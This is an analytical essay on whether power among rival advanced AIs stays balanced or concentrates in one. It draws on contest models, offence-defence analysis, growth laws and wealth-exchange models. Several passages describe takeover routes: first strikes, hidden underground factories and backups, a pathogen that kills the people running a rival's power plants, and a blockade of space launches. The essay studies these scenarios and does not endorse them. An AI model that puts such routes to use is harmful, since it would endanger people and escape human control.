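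In these examples of repeated rounds, each AI spends a fixed fraction of its resources on fighting. An AI that plans would instead change its spending when it got ahead or fell behind. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models this sort of choice in a group of any size. The paper is about human societies, where the players might be families, parties or interest groups.

Each player inherits its predecessor's power, minus a fixed amount lost to decay, and then decides how much to add. Costs are *convex*, so adding power quickly costs disproportionately more than adding it slowly. The players then compete for a fixed amount of resources, which the winner consumes. A player's chance of winning is exp(λ × its power), divided by the sum of that expression over all players. This is the difference formula for many rivals, with λ in place of *k*.

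A small increase in power raises a player's chance of winning, *p*, at a rate of λ*p*(1 − *p*) per unit of power. This rate is highest, at 0.25λ, when the chance is one half. A player with a 5 per cent chance gains only about 0.05λ per unit, so it may decide that more power isn't worth the investment. Its power then decays, its chance falls further, and it has even less reason to invest. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*.

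A player with a 95 per cent chance also gains only about 0.05λ, so it isn't obvious why the leader would keep investing when the others stop. The answer depends on how many players there are. If a stronger player has chance *p* and a weaker one has chance *q*, the stronger player's extra gain from more power is

λ(*p* − *q*)(1 − *p* − *q*)

With only two players, *p* and *q* add up to 1, so this is zero and both have the same reason to invest. If they also face the same costs, the gap between them stays the same, at least until one of them hits an upper or lower limit. With three or more players, *p* and *q* add up to less than 1, and the stronger one always has more to gain. For example, if the chances are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the leader gains 0.24λ from a little more power and each of the others gains 0.16λ. The leader can therefore pull away even without a cost advantage.

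Papazyan proves that only three kinds of end state are stable. In an *inclusive* state, all players have maximum power or all have none. In an *oligarchic* state, at least two players have maximum power and the rest have none. In a *dictatorial* state, one player has power and the rest have none. A later version, *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan 2025), calls the inclusive state "egalitarian".

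Which outcome the group reaches depends on where the players start. In one set of simulations with three players, all three reach the maximum if they start close together. If two start close together and well ahead of the third, the third gives up and the two leaders push each other to the maximum. If one starts far ahead, the others give up and it ends up alone. Shocks can move a group from one path to another, but the further along a path the group is, the larger the shock has to be.

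The players' move towards equality, at least when they start close together, is largely due to the ceiling on power. Below the ceiling, in a group of three or more, the stronger of two players adds power at least as fast as the weaker one. The gap closes only once the stronger player reaches the maximum and has to stop, which gives the weaker one time to catch up. Convex costs help by preventing anyone from getting too far ahead before then.

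It is hard to say what the ceiling for AIs would be. Physics limits how much computing the available matter and energy can support, but that limit is very far away. A higher ceiling gives the leader more time to extend its lead before it has to stop.

### Why large groups concentrate power

In a group of *N* equal players, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, so each gains λ(*N* − 1)/*N*² from a little more power. This gain is 0.25λ with two players, 0.09λ with ten and about 0.01λ with a hundred. Inclusive power at the maximum is stable only if the gain is larger than the marginal cost of the investment needed to offset decay.

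Suppose λ is 4 and the marginal cost of upkeep is 0.5. With six equal players, each has a marginal gain of 0.56 from upkeep, so all of them maintain their power. With seven, the gain falls to 0.49, so they let their power decay. Competition keeps two or three close rivals investing because a little more effort makes a real difference to who wins. It discourages investment in a large group of equals, where each player faces so much total competition that its own effort hardly matters.

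A few oligarchs can avoid this problem. If they have much more power than the rest, each competes mainly with the other oligarchs, however many powerless players there are. The powerless stay that way because each would have to give up more to gain its first bit of power than the better chances would be worth. Papazyan finds that dictatorships and small enough oligarchies can stay stable in groups of any size if the ceiling is high enough. Dictators also hold more power in larger groups, because many individually powerless players together still have some chance.

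The result depends on how the prize's value changes as players join, which Papazyan also considers. If the value grew in proportion to the number of players, each player's gain at equality would be proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*, which doesn't shrink in larger groups. That might fit a society where each new member produces something to compete over, but it fits poorly for AIs that copy themselves while the supply of chips and energy stays the same.

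Papazyan and Hirshleifer seem to disagree about decisiveness. In Hirshleifer's model a high *m* destroys the balance, while in Papazyan's a high λ allows equality to survive in larger groups. The results differ because Papazyan's players respond to each other. If only the strongest can win, a player that is nearly level has a very strong reason to match its rivals. Papazyan adds that a higher λ helps preserve equality only in groups that are already close to it, and makes power concentrate faster in unequal ones.

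Papazyan offers his model as an explanation of the "Iron Law of Oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that a few people always end up with the power in large enough groups. The proof shows that ordinary incentives can lead to this outcome, but not that they caused the concentration of power in real countries, where many other things were going on.

### Do more rivals make the balance safer?

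A larger number of AIs favours a multipolar outcome in the Lag-Attack-Defence model, because the leader has to disable every one of them, but favours concentration in Papazyan's model. These results don't contradict each other, because the models describe different dangers.

In the first-strike model, the danger is a sudden attack, and a finished defence needs no upkeep. In Papazyan's model, a player loses by deciding that staying strong takes too many resources, not by being destroyed. Each extra rival makes that decision more likely because it reduces what every player can expect to win. Power also decays, so a player that stops maintaining it soon has no defence left.

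The first-strike model's optimistic result for large numbers of AIs would be much weaker if finished defences needed constant work to keep up with new attacks, as they do in real computer security. But an AI that might be destroyed if it fell behind would have a much stronger reason to keep investing than a player who would only miss out on a prize.

Failure also means different things in the two models. If a hundred AIs became three strong ones and 97 powerless ones, Papazyan would call the result an oligarchy. By the definition used here, it is still multipolar, because none of the three controls the other two. His result for large groups is mostly evidence against equality among many AIs, and much weaker evidence that one of them will end up with everything. A world might start with many AIs, which makes a successful first strike difficult, and then lose most of them as serious competitors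 over the following years.

### How well do these models fit AIs?

Papazyan's players live for one period and care only about what they win in it, but an AI might plan for centuries. Papazyan finds that the result is essentially the same if players look ahead but are fairly impatient. If they are extremely patient, however, the only stable outcome is that all of them hold the maximum power. Reaching that maximum takes a limited time, while the benefits last forever, so even a player far behind will make the effort to catch up.

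Patient AIs might therefore avoid the discouragement effect. But this result relies on there being a ceiling to catch up to, and Papazyan's model leaves out the possibility that patience encourages war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss models in which peace is better for both sides in the short run, but a war would change their relative positions for a long time afterwards. A side that cares enough about the future may then choose to fight now. A strong, patient AI might therefore attack a weaker one to end the race.

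Both models also describe power with a single number. This works if an AI that is ahead in one way is usually ahead in the others. But one AI might have the best cyberattacks, another the most chips, and a third the most factories and robots. The first might even be able to beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first. No single number can represent that, and the balance among them might last longer than either model would predict. However, a discovery that made one kind of power much more useful than the others could suddenly upset it.

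In Papazyan's model the winner consumes the prize, so winning one period doesn't make a player stronger in the next. This is probably wrong for AIs, because an AI that captures a data centre can use it to design better weapons or run more copies of itself. Papazyan notes that if winners gained power and losers lost it, unequal outcomes would become more likely. Hirshleifer's formula with repeated rounds includes this effect, and there the balance survives only if decisiveness is low. Papazyan's model therefore probably overstates how evenly power would be spread among AIs.

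Costs may not stay convex either. Convexity seems a reasonable assumption now, because a developer that wants twice as many chips next month will have to pay far more than one that can wait two years. But the millionth copy of a piece of software costs no more than the first, provided there is hardware to run it on. If an AI could gain a lot of power quickly and with few resources, its rivals would have less time to respond.

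Finally, neither model includes treaties that limit how much power a player can have. In *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, a comment on Hirshleifer's article, Dowd (1997) objected that the article deals only with anarchies where people settle disputes by violence, and that not every anarchy is like that. Two AIs with no authority above them might settle most of their disputes by bargaining instead.

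Papazyan's conclusions still hold if players can agree to divide the resources peacefully and fight only when they fail to agree. Each player would still want power, because a stronger player can demand more in negotiations. Garfinkel and Skaperdas make the same point about human rivals, who keep arming even when they expect to settle.

An agreement to limit power could do more to preserve the balance. If rival AIs agreed to limit how much computing each could have, and could verify it, they would create the kind of ceiling that lets those behind catch up in Papazyan's model. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that under anarchy the parties have to enforce their own contracts, ultimately through a credible threat of force. The ceiling would then hold only while the AIs that kept to it could still punish one that exceeded it.

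## Will attack or defence be easier among advanced AIs?

If one AI breaks a treaty, the others need effective attacks to punish it and effective defences to survive its attacks. Both depend on the *offence-defence balance*, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. If stopping a $10 million attack costs $1 million, an AI with a fifth of its rival's budget can keep itself safe. If stopping the attack costs $100 million, even the richer AI may not be safe. This balance is different from decisiveness, which is how much an advantage in effort helps whichever side has it.

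### The security dilemma

An AI that only wants to be left alone still has reason to arm, because it can't be sure what its rivals will do. Its rivals can't be sure about it either, so they arm in response, and everyone may end up less safe. This is the *security dilemma*, in which the steps that make one side safer make the others less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the strength of the dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether anyone can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

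Suppose two AIs can each offset one unit of the other's force with half a unit of their own. If the first adds 10 units, the second adds 5, the first responds with 2.5, and so on, so together they never add more than 20. If offsetting each unit takes one and a half units instead, the second adds 15, the first responds with 22.5, and the race continues until one of them runs out of resources.

In this example, both sides build forces that can attack as well as defend. If the rival could build a wall instead, the first AI would have nothing new to fear and the race would end after one step. The two variables give four possible situations.

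| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Even peaceful AIs may strike first | AIs suspect each other, but modest forces can keep them all safe |
| **Preparations look different** | Attack can pay, but peaceful AIs can show that they are peaceful | AIs can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Beliefs about whether attack or defence is easier also matter. Before 1914, many European leaders expected the side that attacked first to win quickly, so they had reason to hurry once war seemed likely. In fact, machine guns and trenches gave defence the advantage. AIs might estimate the balance better than those leaders did, but they would have no earlier wars between AIs to learn from.

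It may also be hard to tell what an AI is preparing for. Backups in deep bunkers and spare power supplies are fairly clearly defensive, but a large data centre could be used for attack or defence, because the AI running in it could switch from repairing software flaws to exploiting them without any change a rival could see from outside. Unless AIs can inspect each other's computations, their situation is probably in the top row of the table.

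Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage, but worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then need large arsenals to deter attack and the wars that still happen are big. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. But an AI might not survive even a war like that, and it may be how one AI ends up with everything.

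### How the balance changes with spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio of attack spending to defence spending needed for a successful attack can change as spending grows. People often treat this ratio as fixed, so that if it takes a $3 million attack to overcome a $1 million defence, it should take $6 million to overcome $2 million. But a wall along half a border is almost useless if the attacker can walk around it, so a defender who doubles its spending and finishes the wall gets much more than twice the protection.

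Their main example is a computer system with a fixed number of flaws, *N*. An attacker and a defender each search for flaws at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found. If the attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, and neither is more than *N*, the expected number of usable flaws is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

Suppose there are 100 flaws. The table's second column gives the number of usable flaws when both sides make the same effort. The third gives the effort an attacker would need to have just one usable flaw on average against the same defender.

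| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Attacker's effort for one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

When budgets are small, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more spending by both helps the attacker. Once budgets are large, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving the attacker few to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

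But attack can remain easier than defence until very late. When the defender has found 90 flaws, an attacker that needs only one way in can find it with a ninth of the defender's effort. Attack takes as much effort as defence only when the defender has found about 99.

This result also assumes that every repair takes effect immediately and that no new flaws appear, but AIs may write new software very quickly. If 20 new flaws appear each month and the defender then finds half of all those present, the number left at the end of each month will settle at about 20 instead of falling to zero.

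However, if the two sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws more often than if they searched at random, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, they find the flaws in the same order, and a defender that spends as much as the attacker leaves no flaws for it to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think the short-run effect of automated searches is unclear, but that defence would win in the long run if defenders could find most flaws and do so faster than new ones appear. With AI, both sides could move from small search budgets to large ones very quickly, because running more copies of a program costs little.

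### When an attack does not pay

In cybersecurity, the *defender's dilemma* is that a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once. There can also be an *attacker's dilemma*, where an attack isn't worthwhile because detection is likely, punishment is severe and the possible gain is limited.

Suppose an undetected attack gains *G*, a detected one fails and costs the attacker *C*, and the chance of detection is *d*. The attack is then worthwhile only if

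(1 − *d*)*G* > *dC*, or equivalently *d* < *G*/(*G* + *C*).

If an attacker would gain 10 if it isn't caught and lose 90 if it is, a detection chance above 10 per cent is enough to deter it. If the gain is 810, the chance has to be above 90 per cent. A complicated attack also gives the defender many opportunities to notice it. If each of 20 steps has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the attacker, the attack has only about a 12 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed.

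Which dilemma matters more depends on what a single successful attack achieves. An AI that has lost some secrets can still punish the thief when it discovers the theft. But if the attack would disable its victim, the risk of detection deters it only if somebody else will punish the attacker.

One reply is that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, could overcome these obstacles. It could build factories underground or in space, where its rivals can't observe them, then attack with a weapon nobody had prepared for and survive the retaliation through hidden backups.

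This argument is convincing if its rivals are much less capable. If they are also superintelligent, they can hide things too, and hidden weapons make an AI more dangerous to attack, as nuclear submarines do for states. A secret base would also start small. If it began with one ten-thousandth of the world's industry, it would have to double more than 13 times to match the rest. It would never catch up if its rivals doubled just as fast. Hiding would help more if the others had agreed to limit their growth, since an AI that cheated would then be the only one growing.

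An AI that survives retaliation only as a hidden copy still hasn't won, because it can't build many telescopes without chips, metal and energy. An unforeseen weapon is harder to rule out, because it might need neither a large base nor much time. The attacker's dilemma is therefore a good reason to expect restraint between AIs that understand each other's abilities, but a much weaker one when someone might have made a secret breakthrough.

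### Cyberattacks

Whether attack or defence is easier may depend on the kind of attack. An attacker can choose its method, so an AI with excellent software security may still lose if its rival can cut its power supply.

In 2026, AISI found jumps in AI cyber ability, which show that offence is improving fast. But its tests measure attack without an equally capable AI defending the target. The results show that systems with today's defences are in more danger, but are much weaker evidence about a contest between two AIs that are equally good at finding flaws. The defending AI could use the same skill to repair its own systems, and it would have full access to them, while its rival might have to work from outside.

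In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts that AI will upset the balance. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises his case that attackers and defenders have both become far more capable in cybersecurity and biosecurity over the last century, but the balance hasn't shifted much. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears of a drastic shift with predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil production peaked. If the comparison holds, more attacks would lead to more spending on defence, much as high oil prices encourage people to find more oil.

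*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that Tabarrok relies partly on deaths in conflict, which don't measure the offence-defence balance. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, for example, although no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Defenders also need time to adjust, and they might not have enough against an AI that could disable them within weeks.

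### Pathogens and missiles

A pathogen could disable an AI by killing the people who run its power plants and repair its computers. Such an attack would be most useful to an AI that had replaced the people who do these jobs for it with robots and had a rival that hadn't. Defence is difficult because it has to cover many possible diseases, while an attacker can choose just one, or release two together. Vaccines and early detection would help, but they may come too late.

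With missiles, more spending on both sides may keep helping the attacker. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, the defender divides its interceptors equally among the incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its missile, ten interceptors against ten missiles let one through on average. A thousand against a thousand let 100 through, and the defender would need 3,000 interceptors to get that back down to one. The defender might eventually fill the sky with interceptors, but they would probably get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that drones may be better at this, because they can hover, coordinate and each attack several targets.

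For nuclear weapons, the ability to retaliate can replace defence. If each side can destroy the other even after being hit, neither gains by attacking first, and neither has to match every weapon the other builds. But deterrence works only if the victim knows who attacked it. A pathogen might not be as easy to trace as a missile launch, and having more AIs may make it harder to work out which one was responsible.

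### Chips and power

An AI still needs chips and electricity, however well it protects its software. Data centres are large and can't move, and other AIs can find them from their power use and waste heat. An attacker may want to capture a data centre or only to destroy it, and the balance between attack and defence could be very different in the two cases.

Capturing data centres resembles a land invasion, which Garfinkel and Dafoe model separately. Suppose there are ten data centres, each with room for at most one battalion of robots from each side, and an attacker loses two robots for every defending robot it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has two battalions, the defender has a fifth of a battalion at every site. The attacker can send a full battalion to each of two sites and lose two-fifths of a battalion at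 each, so 1.2 battalions get through in total. If each side has five battalions, the defender has half a battalion at every site and no attackers get through.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Normandy landings of 1944 as an example. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so the German army spread its forces over many beaches. If both armies had been much larger, Germany might have been able to hold every plausible landing site.

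An AI that could not capture its rival's computers might still be able to wreck them, because that may take only a few drones or missiles getting through, or a broken power line between the sites. This is also why some people hope to deter a takeover by threatening sabotage. The ease of wrecking computers probably favours the attacker at present. It would favour the attacker less if AIs spread their chips over thousands of small sites with their own power, although each chip would then be more expensive to run.

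### Distance in space

People disagree about whether attack or defence is easier in space near the Earth. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence, because an attacker achieves very little by destroying a few of them. The opposite view is that whoever attacks first has the advantage, because space has nowhere to hide and no high ground to fortify.

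Greater distances probably help the defender. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* describes two neighbouring civilisations that each control a galaxy and have no useful technology left to invent. In this scenario, nothing travels faster than light, and each kind of long-range weapon has a serious problem.

A laser gives no warning, but the attacker has to aim it at where the target will be. Even between stars four light years apart, the attacker sees the target as it was four years ago, and the beam takes four more years to arrive. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those eight years would be about 250,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. Very fast projectiles can correct their course, but a defender that sees them coming years in advance can move out of the way. An invasion fleet has to slow down, which makes it visible, and it has to fight far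 from its own factories against a defender whose factories are nearby.

If this is right, AIs that each settled a region of space could probably keep it, and an early division could become permanent. But the argument applies only to rivals that are equally capable and well prepared. A new colony might have only a few machines and no defences for years, and if there were still technology left to invent, an attacker might find a weapon the defenders had never considered.

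One AI could also stop the others from leaving the solar system. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* treats economic power on Earth as a way to gain an advantage in space or keep rivals out of it. An AI that controlled most of the Sun's energy could leave its rivals alive but unable to launch much. It would then get almost everything beyond the solar system without having to fight across interstellar distances.

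Such a blockade would have to be very reliable. If it had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each launch, independently of the others, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of 100. But a single escaped probe wouldn't restore the balance, because the blockading AI could send thousands of its own and settle most places first. The defender's advantage in space therefore helps only if the balance in the solar system lasts long enough for several AIs to establish strong colonies around other stars. After that, an AI that lost its share of the solar system might still keep the stars it had settled.

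## Can a small lead grow until one AI outweighs all the others?

Even if defence becomes so strong that no AI can take anything from another by force, one AI could still end up with almost everything by growing faster than the rest. Whether a small lead grows that large depends largely on how an AI's growth rate changes as it gets bigger.

### Three growth laws

In the simplest case, both AIs' resources grow at the same percentage rate, whatever their size. As with capability, if the rival trails by a fixed time, the leader stays ahead by a constant multiple. With a three-month lag, the leader has 1.19 times as much as the rival if resources double every year, and 8 times as much if they double every month. If an accident destroyed half of the rival's resources, its share of the total would not recover.

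One AI may instead be slightly better at turning resources into more resources. If the leader starts with 1.1 times its rival's resources and grows by 100 per cent a year while the rival grows by 90 per cent, the ratio between them rises by about 5 per cent a year and reaches 10 after about 43 years. The leader has to keep its edge all that time, although the rival has every reason to copy whatever causes it. The leader would also have grown almost nine-trillion-fold by then, so it might run into physical limits first. The lead among published models has changed hands too often to suggest that any developer has a lasting edge of this kind.

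A lead grows much faster if bigger AIs have higher growth rates. Suppose growth is proportional to the square of an AI's size, so an AI twice as large adds four times as much in the same period. An AI that starts at size *s* then has size *s*/(1 − *st*) at time *t*.

| Time | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

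The formula makes the leader infinitely large at about time 0.91, which is impossible, so something has to stop this kind of growth. The two AIs diverge mostly just before that point. If both ran out of energy at time 0.8, the leader would be less than twice as large as its rival.

The rival in the table follows the same path as the leader, a fixed time behind, so the ratio between them rises as growth speeds up. A footnote in the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay on national economies, gives an example. At today's growth of 3 per cent a year, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is 14 years ahead. If growth sped up until economies doubled every two years, the same 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other's.

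Diminishing returns can also shrink a leader's relative advantage, even if nobody opposes it, because an AI's percentage growth rate falls as it gets bigger. If each AI grows at a rate equal to the square root of its size, AIs that start at 4 and 1 reach 49 and 36 after ten units of time. The leader goes from four times the other's size to less than one and a half times.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

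AI capability could grow in any of these patterns, depending on the returns to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures those returns with an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when existing algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. If the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If it is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising by itself. The square-root, exponential and square laws have elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2.

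In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Recursive self-improvement adds a second effect, in which better algorithms produce more capable AIs, which then improve the algorithms further. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of the two effects. If the first were 0.4 and the second 0.5, the total would be 0.9 and progress would still slow down. If the second rose to 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

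By one estimate, AI research would speed itself up if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made it at least 15 per cent more productive, which would double productivity about every five points. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9 per cent per point, or a doubling about every eight points. The gain per point has been rising recently, so AI research may still reach the threshold.

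This estimate rests mainly on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In a note on the paper, METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

We can't tell which law holds from fast progress alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI can improve quickly without any self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Much recent progress has depended on buying more hardware. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that growth slowed, progress in algorithms might slow too, because researchers need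 chips to test their ideas.

AI agents may also have found mainly the easy improvements so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) turns this observation into a formal model. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is one place to measure this. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, and each 1 per cent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. AI agents had made only small contributions by then. That result may soon be out of date, since newer models may be much better at such work.

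Even if AI research starts to accelerate by itself, the leader's share of the world's resources might not grow as fast as its algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding faster training methods, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. An AI could be far better than its rivals at designing AIs and still need years to build power stations.

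### How luck alone concentrates wealth

An AI can also pull ahead of its rivals by luck alone. Suppose two AIs each grow by either 80 or 120 per cent a year, with equal odds and independently of each other. The ratio between them will drift, and after a century one could easily have four times as much as the other.

Repeated dealings between AIs can concentrate wealth much further, as the *yard-sale model* shows. The physicist Anirban Chakraborti introduced the model in 2002, and *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (Greenberg and Gao, 2023) reviews the large literature that followed. In the model, two randomly chosen parties make a fair bet for a fraction of what the poorer one owns. The bet can stand for an ordinary trade in which one side accidentally pays too much.

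Suppose A and B each start with 100 units and always stake 20 per cent of the poorer one's wealth. B loses the first bet.

| | Stake | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | 100 |
| Round 1, B loses | 20 | 120 | 80 |
| Round 2 if B wins | 16 | 104 | 96 |
| Round 2 if B loses | 16 | 136 | 64 |

The second bet is fair, because the average of 96 and 64 is the 80 that B had before. B wins it but is still 4 units down, because it lost 20 on the first bet and won only 16 on the second. A win and a loss, in either order, multiply the poorer party's wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. B's average wealth stays the same only because of rare long winning streaks, and in a typical run its wealth declines. Once B is down to 10 units, it needs 13 wins in a row to get back to 100.

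*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that one party almost certainly ends up with everything. The proof uses the sum of the squares of each party's share of the wealth, which is 0.5 for two equal shares and 1 for a single owner. If two equal parties bet a tenth of all the wealth, the sum becomes 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 whoever wins. Every fair bet raises the sum on average, by twice the square of the stake. Since the sum can never exceed 1, the stakes must eventually shrink towards zero, which happens only when all parties but one have almost nothing.

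Each party's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share, so an AI that begins with 60 per cent has a 60 per cent chance. Smaller stakes don't change these odds, but they slow the process. With stakes of 1 per cent instead of 20, it takes about 400 times as many bets.

Giving the poorer party slightly better odds isn't enough to stop one party from ending up with all the wealth. If each bet is for 20 per cent of the poorer party's wealth, the formula in Greenberg and Gao implies that the poorer party has to win more than 55 per cent of the time to prevent this. If it wins 52 per cent of the time, it gains 0.8 per cent per bet on average, but in a typical run it loses about 1.2 per cent per bet. *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) identifies this range of odds, in which the poorer party's average return is positive but one party still ends up with everything. If parties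 can bet only with their neighbours on a network, several can survive, each richer than its neighbours.

A regular wealth tax, shared out equally, prevents complete concentration however low the rate, but a low tax guarantees little. With ten AIs and a tax of 1 per cent per round, each AI is guaranteed only 0.1 per cent of all wealth. The richer side may also get better terms, as people with money often do. The mathematician Bruce Boghosian describes a model with both effects in Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*. If the advantage of wealth is stronger than redistribution, a tiny group ends up with a fixed share of all wealth, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the strength of redistribution to the strength of the advantage. His estimates for American households in 2016 were 0.036 for redistribution and 0.050 for the advantage, which gives a share of 28 per cent.

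Rival AIs would have no government above them to tax the leader and redistribute its wealth, but leaks of the leader's discoveries could have a similar effect by spreading valuable knowledge to the others.

Trade could also help keep a lead from growing. The yard-sale model keeps total wealth fixed, but real trade usually benefits both sides. If AIs with 120 and 80 units split the gains from a deal equally, getting 4 each, the ratio between them falls from 1.50 to 1.48. The ratio would stay the same if they split the gains in proportion to their wealth.

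The result also depends on the stake being a fraction of the poorer party's wealth. If the loser paid a fifth of its own wealth instead, an AI with 150 units would risk 30 to win 10 from an AI with 50, and wealth would tend to flow back to the poorer one. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) notes that nobody who wants a profit would accept such terms from a poorer partner. But theft doesn't need the victim's consent, and if AIs kept stealing a fixed share of each other's wealth, the richest would lose the most, at least until it spent enough on security.

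### Could one country or company outgrow the world?

The most detailed case for domination without an attack is *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the research organisation Forethought. The essay is about countries, but much of the reasoning also applies to AIs. It assumes that AI will eventually do both mental and physical work. Output could then pay for more AIs and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would accelerate roughly as it does under the square law. Forethought admits that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

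If every country grew separately, the largest would eventually outgrow all the others. But the United States produces about 25 per cent of the world's output, and if all the other countries traded freely with each other, they would act like one economy with 75 per cent and outgrow the United States. To outgrow the rest, a leader therefore has to start with more than half of the total.

Forethought thinks AI could let the United States produce more than the rest of the world combined. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 72 per cent. The analogy is weak, because Britain took four centuries and still ended with less than a tenth of the world's output. It is more plausible that a bloc could outproduce everyone else, since the United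 States and its allies already account for more than half of world output.

A bloc might hesitate to use this advantage because it could later be used against some of its own members. If 51 out of 100 equal AIs traded only with one another and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. Each member might therefore prefer that nobody start. That risk would restrain them less if they could make binding promises never to split again, and it wouldn't restrain a single AI that already had more than half the resources.

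The essay also considers a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. Suppose the company acquires factories, robots and other equipment worth $1 trillion and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. But Forethought originally expected capital to take about a year to double soon after AI could do all human work, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years to match the rest of the world. Forethought later decided that the company would probably have much more advanced AI by the time the race over factories mattered. It now considers the scenario more plausible, but still unlikely.

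### How quickly can rivals copy the leader?

Forethought's main doubt about a growing lead is that others can study the leader's products instead of having to discover each new technology themselves. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce, and DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. The essay concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

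The same delay in copying leaves a leader further ahead when its technology improves faster. If a rival copies everything six months late, the leader's technology stays 1.4 times as productive as the rival's when productivity doubles every year, and 64 times as productive when it doubles every month. Copying that limits a lead well today might therefore become almost useless if progress sped up but the delay didn't shrink.

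One critic, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks the time rivals need to copy the leader's technology wouldn't shrink enough to stop the lead from growing. He argues in the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that people would still need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it. If the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month delay would equal 50 years of normal progress. He also expects leaks to stop once AIs do the research, because rivals would have no employees to hire or bribe.

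The essay's author replied that those behind would have AIs too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as invention because the copier starts with clues. The two then found that they had been imagining different situations. The critic was imagining one country with superintelligent AI and everyone else without it or far behind.

The author's assumption seems better for a contest between several very capable AIs. A rival a few weeks behind could probably reverse-engineer most of what it saw, but an AI would find it easier than a country to keep its secrets. Companies profit from selling the latest technology abroad even when the sale reduces their country's future share of the world economy, whereas a single AI could refuse every sale that helped a rival more than itself.

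### Chips, energy and trade

The leading AI may depend on things it can't make. The Dutch company ASML, for example, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the leading AI offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI instead. A supplier with this choice of customers can demand a large part of the profits, which leaves less for the leader.

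The critic answered that a superintelligent AI might hack ASML, buy it, or hire away its suppliers. The author doubted this would be quick, since much of the knowledge is on computers with no internet connection or in people's heads. Both agreed that ASML would be in a much weaker position if the leader could delay its rivals for years, because ASML would then have nobody else to sell to.

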